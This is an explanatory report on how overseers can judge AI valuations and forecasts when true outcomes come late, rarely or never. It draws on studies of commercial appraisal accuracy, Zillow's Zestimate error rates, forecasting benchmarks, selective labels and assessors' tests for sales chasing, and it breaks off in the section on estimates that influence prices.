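# Overseeing AI judgments when ground truth arrives late, rarely, or never

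## What an overseer sees when outcomes are late, few or missing

AI systems estimate what assets are worth, how likely events are and whether plans will succeed. An overseer is the person or organisation that must decide how far to rely on such a system. The overseer would normally check the system's estimates against outcomes, such as an asset's price, whether an event happened or whether a plan succeeded. For many of these judgments, the outcome comes years later, in only a few cases, or never. Most methods for scoring such judgments come from older fields, mainly property valuation and statistics.

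This report uses one invented example throughout. An AI values 1,000 buildings, and 60 of them sell within a year. For each sale, the overseer calculates the gap between the price and the AI's estimate as a percentage of the price. The gaps have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12%, and 36 of the 60 estimates (60%) fall within 10% of the price. These figures are consistent, because a bell curve centred on zero with that spread has about 60% of its cases within 10 percentage points of zero. The overseer has only the AI's estimates for the other 940 buildings.

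### Delay, small numbers, selection and outcomes that never come

Four separate problems stand between the overseer and a verdict on the AI. They often occur together, but they have different remedies.

Delay is the simplest of the three problems. On the day of the valuation there are no prices, and for some judgments the wait is very long. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test of AI forecasters in which many questions call for eight forecasts each, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 can't be checked until 2034, when probably nobody will still be using the model that made it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, mentions test questions that resolve as late as 31 December 2050. Human forecasters face the same wait. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters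 get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions in a 2022 tournament had known outcomes some three years later, and all 38 were short-term questions, so the sample was unrepresentative as well as small.

An overseer who sees only a few outcomes can miss rare failures, even when those outcomes arrive immediately. If an AI agent destroys data it should have kept in one of every 1,000 tasks, an overseer who inspects 60 randomly chosen finished tasks has a 94% chance of finding no such failure. Inspecting more tasks would fix this but take more work.

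They would not correct selection bias. Owners may sell the buildings that are easiest to price, such as fully let offices on good streets, and keep half-empty ones that have no buyers. If the AI errs badly on half-empty buildings, those errors will not show up in the 60 prices. Sometimes the AI's own advice determines which outcomes are observed. When a lender refuses a loan because the AI rated the applicant a bad risk, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that it also arises when judges refuse bail.

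In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) used simulated populations to separate the effect of selectively hidden outcomes from the effect of small samples. Mansouri computed an interval meant to contain a model's true risk, defined as its average loss over the worst quarter of cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation assumed that the odds of the event among hidden cases were between half and double the odds among otherwise similar visible cases. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the interval's average width fell from 0.614 to 0.147. The part of that width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not have reduced it.

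The hardest cases are those in which the outcome never comes. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives a language model a policy, a country and a year, and asks whether some quantity would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Economists' estimates may serve for comparison, but nobody will ever observe the country without the policy. The unsold buildings present a milder form of this problem, because even a sale next year will not reveal what a building would have fetched on the valuation date. Sometimes another person knows the outcome but the overseer does not, which is why Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, speaks of "delayed, censored, or private" ground truth. Censored outcomes are those that the available record cuts off.

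*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that an observer can sometimes tell which of two parties is better informed while seeing only the result of the option picked. In the model, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options while an adviser recommends one. One of them has all of the other's information and more, and each wants only to appear better informed. If both commit to their choices at the same moment, a score averaged over many rounds can identify the better-informed party. If one can respond to the other's choice, no scoring test of this kind works in general.

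The successful test also leads to poor decisions. With two options in each round, any scoring test that identifies the better-informed party makes the decision-maker choose so badly that the public gets at most half of the possible benefit, which is no better than picking at random. If both parties instead ignore the test and choose as well as they can, an overseer cannot tell from the record whether the adviser's choice would have turned out better. These results are theorems about idealised agents, not experiments on AI systems, but they show that a missing outcome does not always leave an overseer without evidence.

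### Measures of error

Signed error shows whether an estimate was too low or too high. If a building sells for $10 million and the AI had estimated $9 million, the signed error is +10%. If the AI had estimated $11 million, it would be −10%. Absolute error drops the sign, so it is 10% in both cases. Over two such buildings, the signed errors average zero and the absolute errors average 10%, so the AI has no bias but still misses each price by 10%. An AI that put every building exactly 3% below its price would be biased, with both averages at 3%, but it would be a much better guide to any one building. Errors that cancel out matter little to an investor who wants the total value of a large portfolio, but they matter to a bank that lends against a single building.

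Human appraisals show the same divergence. MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations* (2026), from a company that compiles property indices, compares sale prices with the last valuation before each sale. Between 2000 and 2025, prices averaged 2.9% above valuations, while the average absolute difference was 9.3%. Errors for the invented buildings are similar in size, since a standard deviation of 12% around zero implies an average absolute error of about 9.6%.

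Many AI judgments are probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over cases. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports x, the expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when x equals p.

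Suppose the AI always gives a 60% probability that a building's sale price will fall within 10% of its valuation. The price did so for 36 of the 60 sold buildings and didn't for the other 24, so the Brier score is (36 × 0.16 + 24 × 0.36) / 60 = 0.24, barely better than the yardstick.

Yet the AI is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when the events it puts at 60% happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the overseer groups forecasts of similar probability, takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages those gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group. The error in the example is zero, even though an AI that gives every valuation the same 60% doesn't help the overseer tell a sound valuation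 from a doubtful one.

Ranking accuracy measures that ability, and its standard form is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the curve stays the same under any change to the forecasts that preserves their order, so AUC cannot detect bad calibration.

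System A is the AI that always answers 60%, and Systems B and C are two more invented systems. System B gives 30 of the sold buildings an 80% chance of selling within 10% of the estimate and gives the other 30 a 40% chance. The price falls within that range for 24 of the first group and 12 of the second. System C divides each of B's probabilities by ten.

| System | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
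|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: 80% or 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C: 8% or 4% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A ties with B if only calibration is measured, and C ties with B if only AUC is measured. The Brier score responds to both qualities. Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate the cases), plus an uncertainty term that is the same for every forecaster of those events. B's score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, and C's is 0.32 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.52. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which a system ranks cases better than its rival but is still worse overall because its probabilities are so far off.

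Accuracy and calibration don't always go together in current AI models either. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. Its accuracy index, derived from the Brier score, gives 50 to a constant 50% forecast and 100 to perfect forecasts. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, but their calibration errors were much further apart, at 0.058 and 0.110. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on 104 football matches. Gemini had the lowest calibration error, 0.068, but also the worst Brier score and the fewest correct picks. However, the Brier scores, summed over win, draw and loss, ranged only from 0.471 to 0.483, and 104 matches are too few to conclude much from so small a difference.

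None of these measures shows whether people who act on the estimates end up better off. Manchuliantsau treats that as a separate question because answering it requires a comparison with what they would otherwise have done.

### What it means to certify a claim

To certify, in what follows, is to support a stated claim about a stated set of cases, with a stated margin of error. Nothing could certify that "the AI is accurate", because the sentence names no cases, no measure and no margin. For the 1,000 buildings, an overseer might want to certify claims like these:

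- The average signed error is no more than 3% in either direction.
- The average absolute error is below 12%.
- This AI has a smaller average absolute error than a rival system, or than human appraisers.
- No more than one estimate in 100 misses the price by over 40%.
- One of these claims also holds for the 940 unsold buildings, or for buildings that the AI will value next year.

Evidence that supports one claim may barely support another. For example, an AI's valuations can look excellent on average for the buildings that sold, yet be grossly wrong for a few that did not.

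An unrepresentative sample can mislead an overseer about which of two systems is better, even when both are tested on the same cases. Of 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub in 2012, only 53,367 led to loans with known repayment outcomes. Mansouri's study of this data compared three default-prediction models by their average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The model that gave extra weight to defaults during training did best on the accepted loans but worst in estimates for all applicants. Those estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, because 180,903 of the applicants had recorded credit scores below 660 and none of them got a loan. The reversal was therefore estimated rather than observed, but the accepted loans alone could not have ruled it out.

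Mansouri's rule certifies one model as better than another only if the first model's whole range of possible risk lies below the second's. Otherwise the comparison stays undecided. To test the rule, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid some of the outcomes and made 60 comparisons. The rule got 37 right, left 23 undecided and made no errors. A less strict procedure, which assumed that loans with hidden outcomes behave like loans with visible outcomes and the same recorded features, decided all 120 comparisons in a larger set and got 16 wrong.

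Comparisons between AI and people are also weaker when the two did not answer the same questions at the same time. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the extrapolation used to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

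Property appraisal is a useful comparison because appraisers have long faced the same problem. Owners and lenders need values for buildings that are not for sale, and they can check those values against a price only when a building sells. About 28 of every 1,000 US homes changed hands between January and September 2025, according to an analysis by the brokerage Redfin reported in PBS's *U.S. home turnover rate at lowest level in decades* (2025). A sale price is close to a direct measure of what the appraiser was estimating, whereas a judgment about a policy that no government adopted has no comparable outcome. The arithmetic of small and selective samples applies equally to AI, but much of the evidence concerns human appraisers, whose habits may not carry over.

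## How appraisals are checked against later sale prices

Anyone who checks an appraisal against a later sale price must decide which appraisal to use, how to treat money spent on the building between the appraisal and the sale, and how to adjust for market changes over that period. Cannon and Cole (2011) made these choices in *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?*, which compares appraisals with sale prices for 7,214 US offices, shops, apartment buildings and industrial properties sold between 1984 and 2010. Their data came from the National Council of Real Estate Investment Fiduciaries (NCREIF), which collects quarterly property values from institutional investors and publishes an index based on them.

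### Choosing the appraisal

Cannon and Cole started with 9,439 properties listed as sold in the records. They kept only complete sales of properties that had been in the index. They dropped hotels and the eight sales from 1982 and 1983 because there were too few to analyse. After they removed 63 properties with no earlier appraisal, 7,399 remained.

For 3,450 of those, almost half, the last recorded value exactly equalled the net sale price. Managers already knew the terms of the pending sale and had entered the price in place of an appraisal, so these values couldn't show how accurate appraisers were. Cannon and Cole therefore used the second value before the sale, which meant excluding another 185 properties that had only one. Software that reads a building's asking price can also seem better at estimating sale prices than it is.

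Using the appraisal from one quarter earlier doesn't remove every copied sale price. In *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals*, Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues (2023) studied later sales from the same database and found that the sale price had been recorded as the latest appraised value in 47% of 12,956 cases. In 587 cases, the value from two quarters before the sale still equalled the price, so they dropped those cases. Cannon and Cole don't mention such a check, so a few of the smallest errors they found may also come from copied prices.

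### Correcting for spending and market movement

Owners often spend heavily on a building shortly before they sell it. Cannon and Cole therefore adjusted the appraised value for later improvements, so that a new roof would not be counted as an appraisal error. They also adjusted it for any part of the property that the owner had sold separately.

They then "rolled back" each price to the appraisal date by dividing it by one plus the average growth in value of properties of the same type. If a property sold partway through a quarter, they counted only a proportional share of that quarter's growth. If the last recorded value equalled the sale price, they left out growth after the date of that value, since the parties had evidently settled the price by then.

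Suppose an appraiser values a building at $20 million at the end of March. The owner spends $0.5 million on it in the spring and sells it for $22 million in mid-August. Values for that type of building rise 2% in the second quarter and 1% in the third, but only half of the third-quarter rise counts because the sale came halfway through the quarter. Rolling the price back to the end of March gives 22 / (1.005 × 1.02) = $21.46 million, and adding the owner's spending to the appraisal gives $20.5 million. The signed error, (price − appraisal) / appraisal, is +4.7%. Comparing $22 million with $20 million directly would have given 10%.

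This formula divides by the appraisal, whereas the gaps for the invented buildings are percentages of the price. The choice of denominator affects the apparent bias. If a building sells for $10 million, appraisals of $9 million and $11 million give errors of +11.1% and −9.1% under this formula, which average +1.0% although the dollar errors cancel. For gaps as wide as those of the invented buildings, dividing by the appraisal would turn an average of zero into about +1.5%. An overseer comparing an AI's bias with published figures for appraisers should use the same denominator for both.

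The roll-back uses growth figures that come largely from appraisals, so if appraisers are slow to recognise a fall in the market, the correction will be too small. Properties appraised in 2008 later sold for an average of 12.0% less than their appraised value, and the roll-back reduced that gap by only one percentage point.

### What the US sales showed

The absolute difference between the rolled-back price and the appraisal averaged 12.5%, with a median of 8.1%. If the errors had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the median would have been about 10.6%, so a minority of very large misses must have pulled the mean up. Offices had the largest average absolute error, at 13.5%, and apartments the smallest, at 11.0%.

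The average signed error, the measure that matters for a portfolio, was +3.9% when every property counted equally and +5.5% when larger properties counted for more. Cannon and Cole summarise this as an error of 4–5% for portfolios. But errors from different years can cancel out in that figure, so it doesn't show how far off a fund's valuation would be on a particular date.

| Year of appraisal | Signed error, before roll-back | Signed error, after roll-back | Absolute error, after roll-back |
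|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −8.9% | −8.3% | 10.8% |
| 1999 | +2.9% | +2.1% | 7.8% |
| 2006 | +14.5% | +11.6% | 16.5% |
| 2008 | −12.0% | −11.0% | 14.2% |
| 2009 | −8.9% | −3.5% | 13.4% |
| All years | +4.9% | +3.9% | 12.5% |

Appraisals were below sale prices in rising markets and above them in falling ones. In 2006 and 2008 most of the error was shared across many buildings, so a larger portfolio would not have reduced it.

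For 3,872 of the 7,214 properties, the records showed no new appraisal in the quarter that Cannon and Cole used, and the manager had typically carried an earlier figure forward. Weighted by value, the average signed error was +8.1% for that group, +3.4% where the manager's own staff had made a new appraisal, and +2.3% where an outside appraiser had. Outdated figures therefore explain much of the average bias, but not the swings from year to year. Even the new outside appraisals were 16.2% too low in 2006 and 20.2% too high in 2008, relative to the appraised value. They were also no more accurate than in-house appraisals for single buildings, with an average absolute error of 11.7% against 10.8%.

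Some lag is a sensible response to unreliable prices. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simple model in which the best lag is longer when individual prices are noisier, and shorter when sales are more frequent or the market is more volatile. Suppose one comparable building sells each quarter, its price strays from its value by 6%, and the market moves at random by 2% a quarter (both standard deviations). An appraiser who relies on the latest sale alone has a typical error of 6.0%. Averaging the last five sales cuts that to 3.5%, but averaging the last twelve raises it to 4.1% because the older prices are out of date. If the noise doubles to 12%, the best number of sales to average rises from five to ten. Averaging in this way makes each appraisal more accurate, but it also means that all the appraisals lag together when the market turns.

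Cannon and Cole also tested how well market conditions explained the errors. They regressed 106 quarterly averages of the signed errors on five variables: growth in property values, the number of index properties sold, and changes in property income, investors' required yields and construction costs. These variables explained about half of the variation in the averages (adjusted R² of 0.51), and on that basis Cannon and Cole call appraisal error "largely systematic".

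That result applies to quarterly averages. For single properties, a regression that added details such as property type and ownership explained only 7% of the variation in signed error. Averaging over a quarter cancels much of the error specific to each building and leaves the error they share. Market conditions can therefore help explain why a whole quarter's appraisals were too low, but they are little help in identifying which building an appraiser got wrong. Both regressions also used conditions in the quarter of the sale, which nobody knew two quarters earlier.

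Cannon and Cole review three older studies of sales from the same index:

- Cole, Guilkey and Miles (1986) found an average absolute error of almost 9% for 147 sales between 1978 and 1984, when prices were rising.
- Webb (1994) covered 569 sales up to 1992. The error was 13% before 1986 but only 7% in 1991 and 1992, when prices were falling.
- Fisher, Miles and Webb (1999) extended the count to 2,739 sales up to 1998 and found errors between 9% and 12.5%. In 1991, appraisals were on average 13.4% above sale prices.

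The four results are not independent, because the periods overlap and the data come from one source. They give little reason to think that appraisers have steadily improved. The errors that Cannon and Cole measured were largest in 2004–2006, though Webb's figures alone might have suggested steady improvement. Deppner and colleagues, whose sales run to 2021, found an average absolute error of 11.1% and no evidence that errors narrowed significantly over the final decade.

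### Recent figures and other countries

MSCI's August 2026 figures extend the comparison to 2025 and to markets outside the United States. MSCI sells these data and the valuation-based indices built on them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that valuations are dependable. Its long-run average gaps, +2.9% signed and 9.3% absolute, are both smaller than Cannon and Cole's. The direction of the gap again followed the market, with the signed gap averaging −2.6% in the downturn years of 2008, 2009, 2023 and 2024.

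Part of the difference in size may come from method. *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis* (Kakka and Vargas, 2026) describes MSCI's procedure. MSCI ignores any valuation from the three months before a sale, because the appraiser might have known the sale was coming. It then adjusts the valuation forward to three months before completion, when the parties presumably agreed the price, whereas Cannon and Cole adjusted the price back. MSCI also excludes every sale with a gap of 50% or more.

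Because of that last rule, the data can't show that extreme errors are rare. Deppner and colleagues made a similar cut, removing the top 1% of gaps, which lowered the maximum from 377% to about 60%. Some of the excluded gaps were probably data errors, but an overseer who filtered an AI's record this way would also delete the real valuation errors that matter most to a lender.

MSCI argues that appraisers struggle because the market moves quickly, not because they have too few sales to learn from. Across years, the absolute gap between appraisals and sale prices correlated at 0.46 with the size of the change in property values and at only 0.26 with the number of transactions. The second correlation is positive, so the gap was, if anything, slightly wider in years with more sales. Cannon and Cole found a similar pattern, although they had expected the opposite because more sales should give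 appraisers more evidence. They suggest that a high number of sales is a sign of an overheated market in which buyers overpay.

The evidence for MSCI's argument is weak. There are at most 26 yearly figures, so the measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The count also covers all transactions worldwide, not only the sales that MSCI tested. A global total could not show whether an appraiser lacks evidence in a town where nothing has sold for two years.

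Kakka and Vargas break the results down by country. The figures below are for 2025 and give more weight to properties with higher valuations, except for the interval, which is a simple average.

| Country | Sales | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Months from valuation to sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 74 | +0.1% | 5.1% | 5.8 |
| Canada | 97 | −5.5% | 9.0% | 5.1 |
| Germany | 79 | −2.7% | 7.2% | 9.6 |
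| Japan | 177 | +3.6% | 11.4% | 6.9 |
| Switzerland | 131 | +6.4% | 8.0% | 8.3 |
| United Kingdom | 486 | +0.8% | 7.0% | 5.3 |
| United States | 347 | −1.9% | 6.8% | 5.1 |

The interval between valuation and sale does not explain these differences. Kakka and Vargas point out that a longer interval should widen the gap, but Canada had a wider absolute gap than Germany with about half the interval. The gaps also followed different patterns over time. The US signed gap swung from +7.5% in 2021 to −9.0% in 2023, which looks like valuations lagging prices. Swiss prices exceeded valuations in all 23 years with available figures. Cautious appraisers could produce that pattern, and so could owners who sell only when a bid exceeds the valuation, in which case the sold buildings would not represent the rest.

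Appraisals can also lag deliberately. MSCI's *The Risks of Appraisal Uncertainties in Private Real Estate* (2024) warns that fund managers have a reason to delay write-downs, because investors may stay in a fund whose reported value is holding up. By mid-2024, appraisals of US city-centre offices had fallen 43% from their peak, while MSCI's index of transaction prices had fallen 51%. MSCI acknowledges that the managers in its data may own better buildings, which could also explain the gap. Although an AI has no fund to protect, the company that sells or deploys it may have one, and that company may choose when to update the estimates.

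### Predicting appraisers' errors

If appraisers' errors follow a pattern, a model might learn to correct them. Deppner and colleagues tried this on 7,133 US sales from 1997 to 2021. They used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each one to the remaining errors. They trained the model to predict the difference between the logarithm of the sale price and that of the appraisal two quarters earlier, using 50 inputs that included location, occupancy, building age, income, recent spending and the state of the market.

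They divided the sales into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Correcting the appraisals with the predicted errors cut the average absolute error from 11.1% to 9.25% and moved the average signed error from +2.7% to −0.8%. The model explained between 22% (retail properties) and 31% (apartments) of the variation, compared with 7% for Cannon and Cole's regression for single properties. Location accounted for nearly 40% of the model's improvement, which suggests that appraisers miss some differences between neighbourhoods.

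The test was easier than real forecasting. Because the ten parts mixed all the years, the model could be trained on some 2009 sales before predicting others. Its inputs also included market figures from the quarter of the sale. It cut the average absolute error for 2009 sales from 22.8% to 12.8%, but an appraiser working before those sales had neither advantage. Deppner and colleagues say they aim for a better understanding "ex post" (after the fact), and they caution that such models cannot reliably predict a downturn unlike those in their training data. The study shows that part of the error was systematic, but an appraiser might not have been able to remove as much of it at the time.

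An overseer could look for patterns in an AI's errors in the same way, given enough outcomes. A model with 50 inputs fitted to only 60 sales would pick up patterns that were due to chance.

### A price is a noisy measurement

The sale price, which this section has so far treated as the correct answer, also depends on who is buying and selling. Two identical buildings can sell for different amounts on the same day because one seller is in a hurry or one buyer owns the plot next door. Finding a buyer at the appraised value also takes luck. UNC Kenan-Flagler, a US business school, uses NCREIF data to put the chance of such a sale in any given quarter at 12%.

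In *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark*, Yiu and Cheung (2026) write the sale price as P = V + ε, where V is the price to expect given everything knowable before the sale and ε is the effect of the particular buyer, which averages zero. They looked for that effect in 2024 house sales in Auckland, New Zealand, using estimates from an automated valuation model (AVM), software that values a property from data without an individual appraisal. A language model inferred each buyer's gender from their name.

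In 8,692 sales to buyers other than companies, the size of the gap between the AVM's estimate and the sale price varied by about 7–9% with the buyers' gender, after allowing for features such as floor area and age. The gap between the AVM's estimates and the city council's appraisals varied much less with gender. Neither the AVM nor the council knew who the buyer would be. Yiu and Cheung conclude that appraisals are a better benchmark than prices for an AVM meant to estimate market value.

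The evidence for noisy prices is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. Yiu and Cheung acknowledge that the data did not include renovation quality, so different kinds of buyers may have bought houses that differed in ways the AVM did not capture. If an AVM and a council appraiser both miss the same damp problem, their valuations can agree and both be wrong. Prices also remain a fair test of bias under Yiu and Cheung's own equation, because if ε averages zero, it cancels out of the average signed error over many sales. It does inflate the absolute error. But when two systems value the same buildings, independent noise adds the same expected amount to each one's mean squared error, so it doesn't favour either.

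### Separating estimate error from price noise

The gap between a price and an earlier estimate is the sum of three parts:

- **Estimate error:** value on the valuation date minus the estimate
- **Market movement:** value when the parties agree the price minus value on the valuation date
- **Price noise:** the price minus value when the parties agree it

If estimate error, price noise and market movement are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the gap between estimate and price. For the 60 invented sales, the gap's standard deviation is 12%. Suppose the overseer has removed market movement and price noise has a standard deviation of 6%. The standard deviation of the estimate error is then √(12² − 6²) = √108, or about 10.4%. On a bell curve centred on zero, about 66% of the estimates would lie within 10% of the building's value, compared with the 60% that lay within 10%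 of its price. Although the noise is half as large as the gap, removing it lowers the standard deviation only from 12% to 10.4%, because variances add and standard deviations do not. If market movement with a standard deviation of 3% remained, the estimate error would be slightly lower, at about 9.9%.

The 6% figure for price noise is the weakest input, because nobody observes the noise directly. The estimate error would be 11.6% if the noise were 3%, and 7.9% if it were 9%. A company defending its AI therefore has reason to argue that prices are very noisy. But an estimator with no information about the noise cannot have a gap smaller than the noise, so if a rival without access to the bids achieves a gap of 8% on the same sales, the noise is at most 8%.

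Errors in the AI's estimates can also be correlated with errors in the sale prices. If the AI has seen an asking price or a bid, it will tend to estimate too high on the same buildings whose prices are too high. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 12% and price noise of 6% imply an estimate error of 13.8%, compared with 10.4% if the errors are independent. With a correlation of −0.5, they imply 7.8%. Cannon and Cole's 3,450 copied prices are the extreme case, with a gap of zero. If price noise is 6%, the true error of these copied figures is also 6%, because each differs from the building's value by exactly as much as the price does.

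The calculation also requires standard deviations, because it subtracts squares, but Cannon and Cole's 12.5% and MSCI's 9.3% are average absolute errors. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. The large misses in Cannon and Cole's data make that conversion unreliable for real appraisals.

Market movement causes a different difficulty because it affects many buildings at once. If all 60 sales take place in the same falling market, every price drops, and the AI's estimates look too high. The overseer can correct for the fall only with a market measure that doesn't share the AI's lag, and an index of appraisals may well share it.

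## When outcomes leak into estimates, and estimates change outcomes

An estimate can come close to a later sale price without being a good estimate. The estimator may have used the price itself, or an early sign of it such as the asking price. Or the estimate may have influenced the buyer and seller when they agreed on a price. Either way, the small gap between estimate and price makes the estimator look more accurate than it is.

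### Estimates that use the asking price

Zillow, a US property website, uses an AVM to publish a "Zestimate" for about 116 million homes, and reports separate error rates for homes on and off the market. *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), an economic study of how Zestimates affect sales, gives the median errors in March 2022 as 1.9% on-market and 6.9% off-market. In July 2025 Zillow put them at 1.83% and 7.01%. Its August 2026 figures were 1.78% and 7.20%, according to *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* by the estate agent Dan Firks. Between 2022 and 2026 the on-market error fell slightly and the off-market error rose slightly.

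Much of the difference between the two rates comes from the asking price. Once an owner lists a home, Zillow adds the listing data to its estimate. According to an account quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024), Zillow keeps updating the published estimate until the home sells, then compares the last version with the sale price to get the on-market rate. It also runs an unpublished estimate that ignores the asking price, and compares that with the sale price to get the off-market rate. One sale can therefore count towards both rates, with a small error in one and a large error in the other.

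These are Zillow's figures from July 2025 for the whole country and for the three cities that Fu, Jin and Liu studied:

| Area | Median error, on market | Median error, off market | Within 10% of price, on market | Within 10% of price, off market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.83% | 7.01% | 95.4% | 62.7% |
| Austin | 1.83% | 6.20% | 96.0% | 68.8% |
| Boston | 2.45% | 6.74% | 94.9% | 65.8% |
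| Pittsburgh | 2.39% | 11.37% | 93.6% | 45.7% |

The on-market estimates have a slightly lower median error in Pittsburgh than in Boston. Without the asking price, the error is almost 70% larger in Pittsburgh than in Boston.

An asking price can hide such differences. Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 3% for asking prices as estimates of sale prices and 12% for the AI's own valuations of the invented buildings. The most accurate blend of the two puts 94% of the weight on the asking price and has an error of 2.9%. With a much worse AI, whose own error is 20%, the best blend puts 98% of the weight on the asking price and has an error of 3.0%. An overseer who saw only the blended estimates could hardly tell the two systems apart. Either blend should be compared with the asking price alone, which has an error of 3%.

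A buyer looking at a listed home has good reason to want an estimate that uses the asking price. But the on-market error rate applies to only 1.9 million homes, and the owners of the other 116 million can learn very little from it.

The asking price also brings the seller's optimism into the estimate. Fu and colleagues found that Zestimates from before a home was listed were on average below the eventual sale price, while later ones were on average above it in nearly all comparisons. They also found that Zillow was more likely to stop showing a Zestimate when it was far from the asking price. An overseer who scored only the estimates still shown at the time of sale would miss many of the worst errors.

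### Recomputed histories

Zillow's website also has a chart of each home's past Zestimates. The chart may not show what Zillow told people at the time, because Zillow acknowledges that it sometimes recalculates past values when it improves its model. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, a revision of their earlier paper, compared copies of these charts that they had saved at different times. For most homes, the history stayed the same from one copy to the next except around model updates in April and October 2019, when it changed significantly.

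Suppose the model valued a home at $400,000 in 2019, and the home then sold for $460,000. That estimate was 13% below the price. If the current model puts the 2019 value at $450,000, the chart will show an error of only 2%. The smaller error is evidence about the current model, but the owner had to act on the $400,000 estimate.

Zillow says it never uses later information in a historical estimate, so a sale in 2019 cannot affect an estimate for 2018. That rule keeps later sale prices out of the inputs, but hindsight still affects the model's design, because engineers choose a new version partly by how well it performs on past sales.

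### Sales chasing

Property tax assessors must value every property in their area, including those that never sell. They check their work with a ratio study, which divides the assessed value of each sold property by its sale price. Assessors can spoil this check by changing the assessed values of properties after they sell, which is called sales chasing.

Suppose an assessor values 1,000 similar houses at $240,000 each when they are worth $300,000. Sixty of them sell for about $300,000, and the assessor raises those 60 values to match. The ratio study will give a ratio of about 1.00, although the other 940 houses still have a ratio of 0.80.

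The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the main professional body for assessors, describes several ways to detect this in an appendix to its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013). The most direct test compares how much the assessed values of sold and unsold properties changed from one year to the next. If the assessor treated both groups alike, the average changes should be similar. In IAAO's example, values rose by 10% for sold properties but only 2% for unsold ones, which makes sales chasing "a likely conclusion". IAAO suggests ignoring differences below a tolerance such as three percentage points, because in a large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

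Small samples have the opposite problem. If the changes in value for the 1,000 invented buildings have a standard deviation of 12%, chance alone would produce a difference of three points or more between the 60 sold and the 940 unsold about 6% of the time. It would almost never produce an eight-point difference like the one in IAAO's example.

The test also assumes that the sold properties resemble the unsold ones. If owners tend to renovate before selling, an honest assessor will raise the values of sold homes more than those of unsold ones. The Minnesota Association of Assessing Officers' *Selective Reappraisal (sales chasing) Testing* (2013) warns that no single test is irrefutable proof.

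IAAO's standard includes two further tests that use only the sold properties. One splits the sales into those before and after the appraisal date, with prices adjusted for market movement. An assessor could have copied the earlier prices but not the later ones, so the later sales remain a valid test, and consistently better results on the earlier sales point to sales chasing.

The other test checks for results that are too good to be true. IAAO reasons that if ratios had a standard deviation of 5%, which many appraisers think unachievable in most markets, about 32% of them would lie within two percentage points of the average. It treats a larger share as grounds for investigation if there are at least 30 sales. In the 60 invented sales, where the standard deviation is 12%, only about eight ratios should be that close. Zillow's on-market estimates would rightly fail the test, because half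 of them are within 1.83% of the sale price. The appraisal records that Cannon and Cole examined would also fail, because almost half the values exactly equaled the price.

Assessors are still revising these rules. A second draft of a new standard, summarised in IAAO (2026), doubles the minimum spread of ratios expected for most non-residential property because critics called the old minimum unrealistically low. The draft also calls for assessors who confirm sales chasing to redo the study with sales from a period that rules it out. Indiana's Administrative Code requires assessors to consider using at least one of IAAO's detection methods.

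An AI system that updates its valuations whenever new sales data arrive will produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive. If the overseer downloads the current valuations after the 60 sales, those for the sold buildings may closely match their sale prices while the other 940 are no more accurate than before. The overseer can apply IAAO's main test by comparing how much the valuations in each group have changed since before the first building went on the market.

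### Estimates that influence the price

Even an estimate made before any price signal exists can affect the price. Seeing a high Zestimate may lead a seller to ask for more and a buyer to pay more.

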